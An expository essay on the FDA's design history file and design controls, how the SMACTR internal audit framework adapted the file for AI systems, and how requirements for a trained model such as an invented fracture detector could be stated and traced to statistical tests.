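# The FDA design history file as a template for AI system documentation

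## What a design history file is and how design controls produce it

A design history file (DHF) is the set of records a medical device maker uses to show that it controlled the design of a device, from written requirements through tests to later changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required this file from 1997 until February 2026, and it still requires much the same records under another name. Makers build the file as they carry out design controls, the procedures for planning, specifying, reviewing, testing and changing a design and recording each step. In 2020, Raji and colleagues borrowed the file as a template for auditing AI systems inside the companies that build them. How well it suits that purpose depends on what the device file contains and what it can prove.

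### Why the FDA began to regulate design

The FDA's first manufacturing rule for devices, issued in 1978, covered how makers produced, packed, stored and installed their products. It had no controls on design before production, so a maker could follow the rule and still produce a badly designed device. *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) makes the case for adding them. The FDA had studied voluntary recalls from October 1983 to September 1989 and traced about 44% of the underlying quality problems to design errors that adequate design controls might have prevented. The devices ranged from patient chair lifts to pacemakers and ventilators. In a later study of software-related recalls from fiscal years 1983 to 1991, design errors accounted for over 90% of the failures, usually because the maker had not validated the software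 before routine production. Both figures are judgements about causes, made after the fact. They show how often design was at fault, but not how many of those faults design controls would have caught.

Congress authorized design controls in the Safe Medical Devices Act of November 1990. The rule took effect on 1 June 1997, and for the first year FDA inspectors noted failings in design control without taking action on them. The rule applied to every device in classes II and III, the FDA's middle and highest risk classes, and to a few in class I, including any device automated with software. The FDA reasoned that neither verification nor validation could assure a proper design for some devices, especially those with extensive software, so the maker had to control the design process as well as test the result.

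The rule applied only once a maker had decided to develop a design, so it did not cover research and feasibility work. The statute also barred the FDA from using design controls to evaluate whether a device was safe or effective, so inspectors looked at the maker's procedures and methods. A complete file was therefore evidence of an orderly process, but not necessarily of a good design.

### The steps from plan to change

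The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design Controls* (1999) sets out the steps in paragraphs (b) to (j) of section 820.30, and the FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) explains them at length. Tartal's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, an FDA training presentation, gives a small worked example that follows a single word, "portable", through the whole process. It teaches the rule now in force, but the stages come in the same order.

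The maker wrote a design plan that described the design activities, assigned responsibility for them and identified other groups, such as marketing or purchasing, whose work would feed into the design. The maker had to review, update and approve the plan as the design evolved. According to the FDA's guidance, planning matters because schedule pressure has contributed to many design defects that injured people, and a plan lets managers see where that pressure will fall.

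**Input.** A design input is a written requirement precise enough to test. The inputs had to address the device's intended use (what its maker says it is for, for whom and under what conditions), including the needs of the user and the patient. The maker also needed a way to deal with incomplete, ambiguous or conflicting requirements. "Must be portable" does not qualify as an input because it doesn't specify the size, weight, or resistance to shock and moisture, among other things. A requirement that a catheter withstand repeated flexing is also too vague. In the FDA's better version, the catheter must show no evidence of cracking or deformity after being formed into a 50 mm coil and straightened fifty times.

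In Tartal's example, the firm is developing a device for the user to carry and chooses weight as something it can measure. It first writes the requirement as 3 lb ± 1 kg. This mixes units, and since a kilogram is about 2.2 lb, the tolerance would have allowed anything from 0.8 to 5.2 lb. The firm corrects the requirement to 3 lb ± 1 lb and records that as the input. A later test would not have revealed this small mistake, because a 5 lb device would have passed. According to the FDA's guidance, work on inputs for complex designs can take as much as 30% of the total project time.

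**Design output** is what the design work produces to meet the inputs: specifications, drawings, source code and, at the end, the device with its packaging and labeling. The maker had to express outputs in a form that could be compared with the inputs, give or cite acceptance criteria, and identify the outputs essential to the device's proper functioning. Tartal's firm puts its device on a calibrated scale and records 3.2 lb. The recorded weight, the device and the documents for manufacturing it at that weight are all outputs. In a larger project, the output of one stage, once checked, becomes the input of the next, so one broad requirement grows into layers of more detailed ones.

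**Review.** At planned stages the maker held a formal review of the design results. The participants had to include representatives of every function concerned with the stage, any specialists needed, and at least one person with no direct responsibility for that stage. Several companies had objected to an earlier draft because they read it as requiring outsiders to conduct every review. The FDA replied that it wanted an "objective view" and did not intend to exclude the designers. The independence required is modest, since the guidance allows the independent reviewer to come from the same organization, even from a neighboring team, provided that he or she was not significantly involved in the work.

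Even so, a fresh participant can find what the designers missed. The FDA describes a small manufacturer whose surgeon advisers all thought a new design was terrific. Two operating room nurses then joined the final review, where the manufacturer learned that nurses would be the main users, that nobody had consulted any, and that these two disliked some of the features. It changed the design, late and at some expense. Similarly, the 3.2 lb device in the "portable" example meets its requirement, but the review shows that the requirement is incomplete. The team identifies the ocean as a new main setting for the device, with lifeguards, beach patrols and the Coast Guard as users. These people already carry other equipment, so the team has to find out how they carry it, and then adds a design input that the device must fit in a specified emergency bag.

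**Verification.** The maker checks by test, inspection or analysis that the design outputs meet the design inputs. Tartal's firm gets samples of a standard Coast Guard emergency bag and confirms that the device, which measures 3 by 2 by 1 inches, fits in a packed bag and adds 2 to 4 lb.

Verification becomes hard to manage once there are hundreds of requirements. Traceability helps by recording links from each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and to the test that shows it does. Section 820.30 did not mention traceability, but the FDA's guidance, which leaves the choice of verification methods to the maker, describes a traceability matrix as a useful one, particularly for software. This is usually a table that lists every input requirement beside the section of the output documents or the software module that satisfies it. A maker can also build the table in reverse, linking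 each design feature to the requirement behind it. A feature with no requirement points to a hidden assumption, which may be needless complexity or a real requirement that nobody had written down. Under the current rule, Tartal lists traceability methods among the things a design plan should note.

During **validation**, the maker checks that the finished product meets users' needs and its intended use. In the FDA's example of a building, verification checks whether there is a fire alarm within 50 meters of every location, while validation checks whether people can hear the alarm throughout the building. The rule required tests under actual or simulated conditions of use, on initial production units or their equivalents, with software validation and risk analysis where appropriate. The FDA ruled out laboratory prototypes because the people who build them usually know more, and work under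 better controlled conditions, than regular production staff.

To test whether the device is "portable", the firm places production units in emergency bags that Coast Guard personnel use at multiple locations. The personnel report that the added weight is negligible and that having the device in the bag is necessary and important, neither of which the firm could have learned by weighing the device.

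**Transfer.** The maker then had to translate the design correctly into production specifications. In the example, the maker would confirm that the factory can make units that meet the weight, the dimensions and every other output requirement.

Before putting a design change into effect, the maker had to identify and document it, validate it (or verify it, where that was enough), review it and approve it. The FDA did not expect records of every early idea. The duty began when the maker approved the first inputs and continued after the product reached the market, with more documentation for more significant changes. Small changes counted too; the agency had seen a slightly heavier valve disc lead to a ventilator recall. Late in Tartal's example, the firm decides that the device should fit the pocket of an issued life vest. This is a new input, so the firm repeats most of the cycle. It draws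 up specifications and drawings to suit the pocket, verifies that production units meet the specifications and fit the vests, and tries the same units as part of the life-vest package in real-world conditions.

Laid out like this, the steps look like a one-way sequence, though the FDA acknowledged that real projects loop back.

### What the file holds

The steps left records behind them, and for most steps the Code of Federal Regulations also specified who had to sign or take part.

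| Step | Who approved or took part | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An approver of the maker's choosing | The current plan, with responsibilities and links between groups |
| Input | One or more designated individuals | Written requirements, with signed and dated approval |
| Output | One or more approvers, before release | Outputs and acceptance criteria, with signed and dated approval |
| Review | All functions concerned, needed specialists, and someone without direct responsibility for the stage | Results, design reviewed, date and reviewers' names, in the DHF |
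| Verification | Whoever performed it; no independence required | Results, design, methods, date and names, in the DHF |
| Validation | Whoever performed it; no independence required | Results, design, methods, date and names, in the DHF |
| Transfer | Nobody specified | A procedure for turning the design into production specifications |
| Changes | An approver of the maker's choosing | The change, its validation or verification, its review and its approval |

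The regulation defined the design history file as "a compilation of records which describes the design history of a finished device". Paragraph (j) required one for each type of device, and it had to "contain or reference" the records necessary to demonstrate that the maker had developed the design according to its approved plan and the regulation. An earlier draft required "all" such records. The FDA deleted the word after complaints, but warned that the file should still contain the complete history of the design process. The draft also called the file the "design history record", a name the agency dropped because it had the same initials as the device history record, another document in the same regulation. A third document, the device master record, held the current specifications and instructions for making the device, and the history file was the evidence of how the maker had arrived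 at them.

The words "or reference" gave makers a good deal of freedom. The file could be an index that pointed to engineers' notebooks, memoranda, emails and plans in several departments, and the FDA's guidance says these need not be in a single location. The aim was for the maker to be able to get the information when it needed it.

One recall shows what can happen when a manufacturer lacks design records. A feeding pump, which delivers liquid food through a tube under the control of a microprocessor, was behaving erratically, and some symptoms pointed to the software. The manufacturer then admitted that it had no copy of the source code. A contractor had written the program and delivered only a master memory chip, which the manufacturer duplicated for each machine. The contractor had withdrawn after a contractual dispute, leaving the manufacturer with no rights to the code and no practical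 way to maintain it. For this and other reasons, the pump became the subject of a mandatory recall, and all known units were destroyed. A proper file would have given the manufacturer something to inspect and repair, or shown before the pump went on sale that an essential design output was missing, though it would not have made the software correct. The FDA calls the case extreme but says it has many similar ones on record, often with innocent causes such as expired contracts, departing employees, and designers who forget within weeks why they made a decision. The agency considers the manufacturer the main beneficiary of the file.

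### The rule since February 2026

On 2 February 2026 a new regulation replaced the one that had created the file. In the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the government's online text, section 820.30 is now empty and marked "Reserved". Section 820.10(c) instead requires makers of the same range of devices to comply with clause 7.3 of ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for quality management in medical devices. Under section 820.10(e), failure to comply with any applicable requirement makes a device "adulterated", and both the device and any person responsible are open to regulatory action. A device can be adulterated in this sense because of missing design records alone, even if it is not contaminated.

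The final rule no longer uses the term "design history file". When commenters asked whether it still applied, the FDA (2024) explained in the preamble that it had dropped the term because ISO 13485 does not use it and already requires most of what the old record types contained, so separate requirements were unnecessary. The FDA also wanted to align US law with the rules of other countries. Many manufacturers had been following two similar sets of requirements, and the agency estimated that moving to a single set would save a net $532 million or so a year. The design history file's replacement is the design and development file of clause 7.3.10. According to the FDA, it must contain or reference all the records necessary to establish compliance with the design and development requirements, including the plan and the procedures. Tartal adds that manufacturers must keep one for each device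 type or family, and that it covers changes.

The FDA describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar, which seems right for the file itself. Risk has become more prominent. The old section mentioned risk analysis only under validation, but manufacturers must now take the results of risk management into account when they write the inputs. The new requirements no longer explicitly require design reviews to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. Clause 7.3.5 calls for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialist personnel. Commenters pointed out the change, and the FDA agreed. It still speaks of the "important contribution of independent review", but lets each manufacturer choose who attends. The same rule also ended the exemption that had kept internal audit reports out of FDA inspections.

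## How the SMACTR audit framework borrowed the file for AI

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed that companies audit their own AI systems before release and record the audit in a version of the design history file. The nine authors, most of whom worked at Google, worried that outside audits tend to come after a system has harmed people, and that outsiders can usually test only a system's outputs. An internal team can also examine the training data and earlier versions of the model, and it can still argue for cancelling the launch.

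"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" adapts methods from industries with a longer history of auditing. It takes checklists and the analysis of possible failures from aerospace, the internal auditor's free access to staff and records from finance, and design controls and the design history file from medical devices. The resulting framework, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. The audit checks whether a product fits the organization's own declared principles. The paper recommends the process as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

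### The five stages

To show how an audit would run, Raji and colleagues invent a consultancy, Company X, with five AI principles: transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. It tries SMACTR on two clients' projects: a smile detector to trigger the cameras in photo booths, and a tool to screen possible cases of child abuse. Both projects are hypothetical, so they illustrate the method but provide no evidence that it works.

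Scoping starts with two documents from the product team, a description of the product's requirements and a statement of the principles it should follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment, which covers whom the system could harm and how severely. They should consult independent experts and marginalized groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The auditors barely examine the system at this stage. The photo booth seems unlikely to cause much more than inconvenience and some dissatisfied customers, whereas a bad screening tool could contribute to a child's death or the separation of a family.

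During Mapping, the auditors find out who built the system and how, and what records already exist. They produce a list of the people involved, a map of the development process, an overview of the engineering, and a report or transcripts from their interviews with staff. The interviews are meant to uncover decisions that the performance figures don't show. For example, a team that prefers false alarms to missed cases has made a value judgement, even if nobody described it that way.

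The failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) also begins here. It systematically lists the ways a product could fail, with the consequences and priority of each. Engineers had long used FMEAs for aircraft and medical devices, but Raji and colleagues knew of none that covered the ethical risks of a large commercial AI system. In their example, the FMEA identifies risks in the seemingly harmless photo booth. The smile detector may shut out autistic people whose expressions differ from the norm, people from cultures where a formal picture calls for a straight face, and anyone who wants a serious photograph. For the screening tool, false alarms could overwhelm staff and break up families that might have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.

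In Artifact Collection, the auditors work through a checklist of documents that the product team should already have. Two of these, the model card and the datasheet, were recent inventions in 2020. A model card briefly states a model's intended use, test results and limits. A datasheet gives similar information about a dataset, especially how its makers collected the data. Ideally the product team writes both during development. If documents are missing, the auditors may write them or require the team to write them retroactively.

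The smile detector's model card includes a warning that treating a smile as proof of happiness would be misuse. Its datasheet describes CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 face images with labels such as "smiling". Raji and colleagues report that 14.2% of the faces are lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned. Their cited source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), has these figures the other way round, with 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. The audit later suggests adding more people from underrepresented groups to the training data, so an engineer who relied on the printed figures would add people from the wrong group. A checklist used only to confirm that a datasheet exists would not catch this error.

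In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures that the FMEA ranked highest. They record the results and chart each ethical risk as high, mid or low based on its likelihood and severity. They give the smile detector images chosen to confuse it, and in the example it performs worse for some underrepresented groups, which puts the fairness principle at risk. For the screening tool, they invent profiles of varied people and change details that correlate with belonging to a vulnerable group, to see whether the model has learned biased associations with race or socioeconomic status.

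Finally, in Reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles and complete the risk analysis. They work with the engineers to write a plan for reducing the risks. The photo booth's plan might include retraining the detector on more diverse faces, adding a privacy notice, and leaving the automatic trigger off until the customer agrees to it on screen. Company X could then approve the product. The screening tool may stall at this stage, or the company may cancel it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the question of how close to equal the error rates must be across groups. They propose no thresholds but suggest that the field could develop some like those in safety engineering.

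### Two uses of the history file

During Mapping, the auditors do a "design history file review" of whatever documents exist about the product's development and past versions. In Reflection, they use a new file, the algorithmic design history file (ADHF), which collects the documents from the whole audit. The ADHF should let a reader reconstruct the key decisions, and the audit team condenses it into a summary report.

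Raji and colleagues give the ADHF only two short paragraphs. They also published a worked example of the photo booth audit, with templates for most of the recommended documents, but it omits the ADHF, test results, interview transcripts and summary report. A company that wanted to adopt the ADHF would therefore have no example of a finished file to follow.

| | Design history file | Algorithmic design history file |
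|---|---|---|
| Why it exists | The law requires it for most devices | The organization has chosen to audit a system |
| Contents | Records of the design process, or references to them | Documents from the audit, or pointers to them |
| Standard | The approved design plan and the regulation | The organization's own ethical values |
| What it should show | That the maker followed the plan and the regulation | That development fitted those values and the benefits outweigh the risks |
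| Timing | Grows as the design proceeds | Comes together at the end of the audit |
| Approval | Signatures and dates for inputs and outputs | No signatures specified |
| Outside reader | FDA inspectors | None, unless the organization shares it |

The most consequential change is the standard the file is judged against. A device maker writes its own design plan but must follow a regulation it didn't write, whereas Company X chooses its own principles. Raji and colleagues report the criticism that corporate AI principles are vague and provide little accountability, but use them because they have nothing more formal. Yet the ADHF must show not only an orderly process, as the device file did, but also that the product is worth its risks, which is a lot to ask when the file's owner also sets the standard.

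Documents written late are also a weakness, because designers soon forget their reasons. An auditor who writes a missing model card after the fact may describe the model accurately, but the card will contain little about what the developers knew or considered when they built it. Raji and colleagues treat writing documents late as a stopgap and better record-keeping as a remedy for next time. An ADHF would be more convincing if it marked which documents were written during development and which during the audit.

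Raji and colleagues also describe the device file as including an extensive risk assessment and hazard analysis that the maker must keep updating, but section 820.30 mentioned risk analysis only under validation. Their description fits the current rule better. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024), the old regulation applied risk management only to design controls, while the new one extends it across the product's life. Risk management was the leading source of adverse observations in the first inspections under the new rule, from February to mid-April, according to *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. SMACTR's emphasis on failure analysis thus comes more from safety engineering in general than from the rule that created the file.

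### Who reads the records

An FDA inspector can demand a manufacturer's design records during a visit. If the manufacturer keeps them at another site, the FDA expects to have them by the next working day or two. Under SMACTR, a company's own employees conduct the audit and present their findings to its leadership and product teams. Raji and colleagues hope the documents will also help outside auditors, but the company decides whether outsiders see them.

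Device makers have internal auditors too. Under the old FDA regulation, reports of internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews were exempt from inspection, unlike the design file. Many commenters asked the FDA to keep the exemption, and several feared that without it the reports would become less complete or less useful, presumably because people write less frankly when an inspector may read what they write. The FDA refused, pointing out that other countries' regulators offered no such exemption and that its own investigators could already see much of the underlying information, such as complaints and the corrective actions that followed audits.

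SMACTR combines these two kinds of record. Its audit report summarizes its design file, and both stay inside the company. The commenters' worry about frankness is a reasonable argument for keeping them private, at least while auditors are still looking for faults. But this secrecy also lets a company receive a damning report, launch the product anyway and tell nobody.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge the limits of internal audit. Internal auditors share an interest with the organization they audit, and they cannot claim a "view from nowhere". They must take care that the audit does not become reputation management. Raji and colleagues add that in finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audit is only one part of a wider system of required checks.

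Two years later, Raji argued for the rest of that system. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that AI policy has relied too heavily on audits that companies commission, pay for and control. They say that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Internal audits can also miss people whom a product affects but who aren't its customers. For example, a company that sells policing software will naturally listen to the police, but residents may want something different from the software.

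The paper's evidence on auditor independence comes mostly from other fields. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the firm under audit did. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Neither study concerns AI, but the incentive to please a paying client doesn't seem unique to factories. The paper recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them, with an oversight board to set standards for their work.

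Raji and colleagues note that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and need not act on the findings. HireVue, which sells automated job assessments, commissioned an audit that reviewed the documentation of just one assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. An ADHF would not solve this problem, because an outside auditor who could read the file but not test the system would depend on whatever the company had chosen to write down.

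### The medical version

SMACTR's best-documented use is in medicine. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) keeps the five stages but uses them to look for the worst mistakes a medical AI system could make. Both developers and hospitals can carry out the audit. Developers can respond by retraining the model or changing its threshold for a positive result. Hospitals usually cannot alter the model, but they can add human checks, restrict use to certain patients or withdraw the system. The auditors therefore need less access than SMACTR assumes. Liu and colleagues consider the full training data a low priority and think that testing the model on new cases provides most of the benefit of seeing its code.

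In Liu and colleagues' scoring method for the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the auditor rates each failure for severity, likelihood and how easily staff would detect it, then combines the ratings into a "risk priority number". They use this number only to rank the risks, and warn against treating any particular value as safe.

The medical adaptation of SMACTR leaves out the design history file. The paper's diagram of the original SMACTR includes the file under Reflection, but in its diagram of the medical version, that stage ends with a summary report and a plan for the next audit. The paper does not explain the omission. One likely reason is that a hospital has no design history to compile, and the manufacturer of a regulated device must keep one anyway. Other documents cover some of the same material. The summary report includes all the collected records and final decisions,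 and auditors should gather documentation of changes between versions of the model.

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tried the method on a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The researchers had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They first compared it with five radiologists on 400 other images from the same hospital, half of them showing fractures. The model scored 0.994 and the radiologists 0.969 on a summary measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

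For the audit, the team defined the model's intended use and impact, completed an FMEA and compared the model's performance across groups of patients and types of fracture. These planned comparisons showed no obvious problems. A radiologist then looked at every error and noticed that patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, appeared among them too often. The team went back through the 400 images and found six such cases. The model was wrong on three of the six, compared with ten of all 400 (2.5%). It had also missed one badly displaced fracture that a person would probably have found obvious.

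Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say the audit was meant to discover possible problems, not to measure them. It still led to a proposal that the developers could change the intended use to exclude patients with deformed bones if further monitoring confirmed the pattern.

The study's most serious finding came from ordinary external validation and did not depend on the audit. When the researchers ran the model on 81 images from Stanford University Medical Center, its summary score remained high, at 0.980, but at the threshold they had chosen in Adelaide it caught only 75.0% of fractures, down from 95.5%. They judged that the system would be clinically unusable at Stanford without a new threshold. The audit itself identified a kind of patient for whom the high average was misleading.

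Oakden-Rayner had helped develop the model and carried out the audit, so this was also an audit by insiders. It was a research project with no outside funding, and the model was not yet in clinical use, so it provides little evidence of how well SMACTR would work in a company with a launch date.

Public evidence of such use is hard to find, although an internal audit need not leave any. Recent papers mostly treat SMACTR as a point of comparison. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a proposal for continuous checks on AI agents, rates it as a repeatable audit process with clearly defined stages, roles and documents. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examines the social network from outside, using the available part of its code, and notes that SMACTR depends on cooperation from the company. The auditors recorded a dead end wherever the available code ended. They compare their list of dead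 ends to what SMACTR's Mapping and Artifact Collection stages would produce if nobody at the company would talk to the auditor.

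## Stating requirements and tracing them to tests for a trained model

When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited their hip-fracture model, a radiologist noticed the model's trouble with abnormal bones only by looking through its errors afterwards. Design controls instead require the maker to write down what the product must achieve, and for whom, before testing whether it does.

### A worked entry for a fracture detector

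Suppose a company is developing software that marks possible fractures on X-rays for emergency doctors. The example and its figures are invented. The company wants the software to rarely miss a fracture, whoever the patient is. Like "must be portable", this is too vague to be a design input. The company therefore decides to measure sensitivity, the share of real fractures that the software marks. It requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 90%, both overall and in each subgroup of patients that the input names.

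The interval serves roughly the same purpose as a tolerance on a machined part. The FDA regards a diameter of 3.5 mm as an incomplete specification and prefers 3.500 ± 0.005 mm. "90% sensitivity" without an interval is also incomplete, because software that found nine out of ten fractures would meet it, even though a sample that small is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 60%.

The company uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. If the software finds a share p of n fractures, the two ends of the interval are

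(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96 for 95%.

| Record | Entry in the file (invented) |
|---|---|
| User need | Doctors need software that rarely misses a fracture, whoever the patient is |
| Design input | Lower 95% bound on sensitivity of at least 90%, overall and in each named subgroup |
| Design output under test | Model version 1.0, with its threshold for marking a fracture |
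| Method | Wilson interval, on X-rays that the team kept out of training |
| Result, all patients | 465 of 500 fractures found: 93.0% (90.4 to 94.9). Pass |
| Result, patients with abnormal bones | 46 of 50 fractures found: 92.0% (81.2 to 96.8). Fail |
| Decision | Do not release for patients with abnormal bones; collect more cases |

The failed result shows only that 50 fractures are too few to tell whether the software is worse for patients with abnormal bones, since 92% is nearly the same as 93%. To pass, the software had to find every fracture, because finding 49 would give a lower bound of 89.5%. Software with a true sensitivity of 95% would find all 50 only about 8% of the time. If the rate stayed at 92%, the company would need about 865 fractures from such patients to pass. A reviewer could have caught the problem before the test was run by doing this arithmetic on the test plan.

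The company could delay the release, or exclude these patients from the intended use and sell the software for everyone else. Excluding them helps only if doctors can recognize such patients before relying on the software, which the company would have to check in validation. It could also lower the 90% requirement, but the input is an approved document, so the file would have to show who changed it and why. If the company collects more cases, it should fix the number in advance, because a team that keeps adding X-rays until the bound meets the 90% requirement will pass more often than it should.

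The file also needs an input for false alarms, since software that marked every X-ray would have perfect sensitivity. Every input needs a pass mark too. The FDA describes a manufacturer that claimed to comply with an industry standard on shock and vibration. A reviewer looked up the standard and found a test method but no criteria for passing. A model card that lists accuracy by group has the same gap if nobody set the required accuracy for each group beforehand.

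### Tracing a requirement around the weights

In conventional software, the links from requirement to test are fairly concrete. *Introducing Traceability in GitHub for Medical Software Development* (2021) describes a scheme for teams using GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code. The team refines user needs into system requirements, and those into high-level and low-level software requirements. The design output is the contents of the change requests that implement these requirements. A reader can follow the links from a requirement to the particular lines of code that meet it.

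The fracture detector has other outputs besides code:

- the version of the training data
- the labels that mark each fracture, with the instructions for the people who drew them
- the training code
- the settings, such as the length of training and the threshold for marking a fracture
- the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's response to an image

The FDA treats an item as design output if it results from a planned design task and defines or describes part of the design. All five can qualify. The weights are most like machine code, which the maker ships but people cannot easily read. A company left with only the weights would be much like the feeding-pump manufacturer with its master chip. It could copy the product but would struggle to rebuild or repair it.

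No particular weights correspond to the requirement about abnormal bones. Training repeatedly measures the model's error on a batch of images and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and a single weight can affect the response to many kinds of image. Raji and colleagues noted in 2020 that it was often difficult to interpret model weights, let alone relate them to system requirements. The training goal may also differ from the requirement. If training minimizes the average error, a group that supplies one fracture in ten has little influence on the result, whereas the design input gives that group its own pass mark.

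The company therefore has to trace the requirement through the data and the tests. It can link the requirement to the training images from patients with abnormal bones, the checks on those images' labels, any setting that gives the images extra weight, and the test on 50 fractures. If the software later misses too many fractures in these patients, the company can check each of these for the cause.

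Tracing each feature back to the requirement behind it is hard for a trained model, because the model has features that nobody asked for and nobody can fully list. For example, if hospitals X-ray their most badly injured patients with portable machines, a fracture detector might learn to recognize images from those machines as well as fractures. A traceability matrix would not reveal this. A test on portable X-rays of uninjured patients might, but somebody would have to think of it, perhaps while working through a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

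Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen (2024), in *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU*, maintain that AI components come under the same overall design controls as other medical software. They compare training data to a raw material that the maker should be able to trace to its source, and say it should represent the intended patients. Because some models behave probabilistically, makers need to verify them statistically on data kept separate from the training set. When a model follows steps that no person wrote, makers should have colleagues review its architecture, training data and validation as well as its code.

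Traceability is useful for machine learning even though it cannot explain why a model passed its tests. A trace through data and tests can show that nobody tested a subgroup, or that the subgroup's labels came from an unreliable source. Granlund and colleagues report that their approach has worked in real projects, but they did not formally evaluate it, and Granlund works for Solita, the Finnish company that developed it.

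Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, only partly fills the gap. By late 2026, researchers could translate some of a model's internal activity into text, but they had no complete account of how a large model works. A maker could include such findings in the file as supporting evidence but would still need the tests.

### Models with no single intended use

The chain from requirements to tests starts with the intended use. For devices, intended use can distinguish two nearly identical objects. Raji and colleagues give the example of a tongue depressor and a Popsicle stick, and point out that the same algorithm might identify cats or tumors, with very different risks. A general-purpose language model is harder to fit into this process because people use it to write letters, fix code and ask about their health, and its developer cannot list every use in advance.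 Without a stated use, the developer has nothing to validate the model against and no obvious way to choose the subgroups.

One solution is to keep a separate file for each deployment. The company that builds a product on the model states the product's intended use, sets the requirements, runs the tests, and treats the model as a component. The EU's AI Act allocates responsibility similarly. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes "high-risk" takes on the duties of its provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, advises companies to work out in advance which modifications would trigger new obligations.

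The new provider may know little about how the original developer trained the model. Article 25 requires the original provider to share sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, but it exempts a provider that has clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Also, no one opens a new file when a patient uploads an X-ray to an ordinary chatbot.

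Another solution is to write requirements for the model's behavior in any setting. Some developers already publish such specifications, including OpenAI's Model Spec. By the FDA's standards, many of their statements would be concepts and not yet design inputs. For example, "The model should admit when it does not know" is, like "must be portable", too vague to test as written.

A developer could test the requirement that a model admit when it cannot answer by writing 500 unanswerable questions and requiring a lower confidence bound of at least 99% on the share where the model admits this. A perfect score would give a lower bound of 99.2%, while one lapse would reduce it to 98.9% and the model would fail. Even a model with a perfect score could still lapse about once in 130 questions. The result also applies only to questions like those in the test, whereas the company that makes the fracture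 detector can at least sample X-rays from the kind of hospital that will use its product.

For high-stakes uses, a separate file for each deployment is better because it restores a definite patient group and pass mark. A behavior specification could still support that file if the product's maker can cite the developer's tests of a named model version. For an ordinary chatbot with no narrower declared use, the specification may be the only source of design inputs.

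### Where research ends and the file begins

The FDA allows makers to build a quick prototype to test whether an idea is feasible before they write the design inputs. It warns them not to mistake the prototype for a finished design, because such early prototypes lack safety features and don't account for variation in manufacturing. Tartal recommends starting design controls as research ends or after a proof of concept, and notes that makers must start them before any clinical evaluation.

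This boundary suits machine learning less well. Engineers normally redesign a hardware prototype, but a company can put a model from a feasibility study straight into a product or use its weights as the starting point for the next version. By then, the researchers may have made the main choices about data. In the invented example, they might have taken whatever X-rays one hospital would share, left out patients with metal implants and used old radiology reports as labels. Those choices would largely determine which patients the detector works for, but the file might begin with an entry for "training data, version 1.0" that doesn't explain them.

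The test data may also no longer be usable for verification. If the researchers tried fifty models on the same X-rays and kept the best one, its score on those X-rays is probably too high, and the company needs new X-rays.

Granlund and colleagues include the feasibility study in their lifecycle. They want the maker to settle the intended purpose at the start and to check whether it can get good data. A company that has already done its research could review the dataset as it would review a part from a supplier. It would record how the researchers chose the data, or collect the data again if nobody remembers how they chose it.

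The FDA's guidance also allows a company to leave a number in an early design input "to be determined", which is useful when nobody yet knows what accuracy is possible. The number should still come from what patients need. If the company chooses 90% only because its prototype scored 93%, the requirement describes the model it already has.

### What the FDA and the EU want makers to record

The FDA's guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still a draft labelled "Not for Implementation", and its recommendations are nonbinding. It was released on 6 January 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The draft covers what to include in an application to market a device with an AI function, and how to design, develop, deploy and maintain one. Its appendices include an example model card and an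 example public summary that contains a model card. The FDA's agenda for device guidance puts the final version on its lower-priority B-list. Manufacturers must still keep the general design and development file, a requirement that applies to AI devices such as fracture detectors much as it does to catheters.

The AI Act is more specific about trained models. *Annex IV* lists the technical documentation that the provider of a high-risk system must draw up. The provider must describe where the training data came from and how it obtained, selected, labeled and cleaned them. These requirements extend into the earlier period that US design controls treat as research and do not cover. The provider must also explain its main design choices and assumptions, any use of pre-trained systems, and what it designed the system to optimize. Stating what the system optimizes would reveal a mismatch if it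 was trained to minimize average error but required to reach a pass mark for every subgroup.

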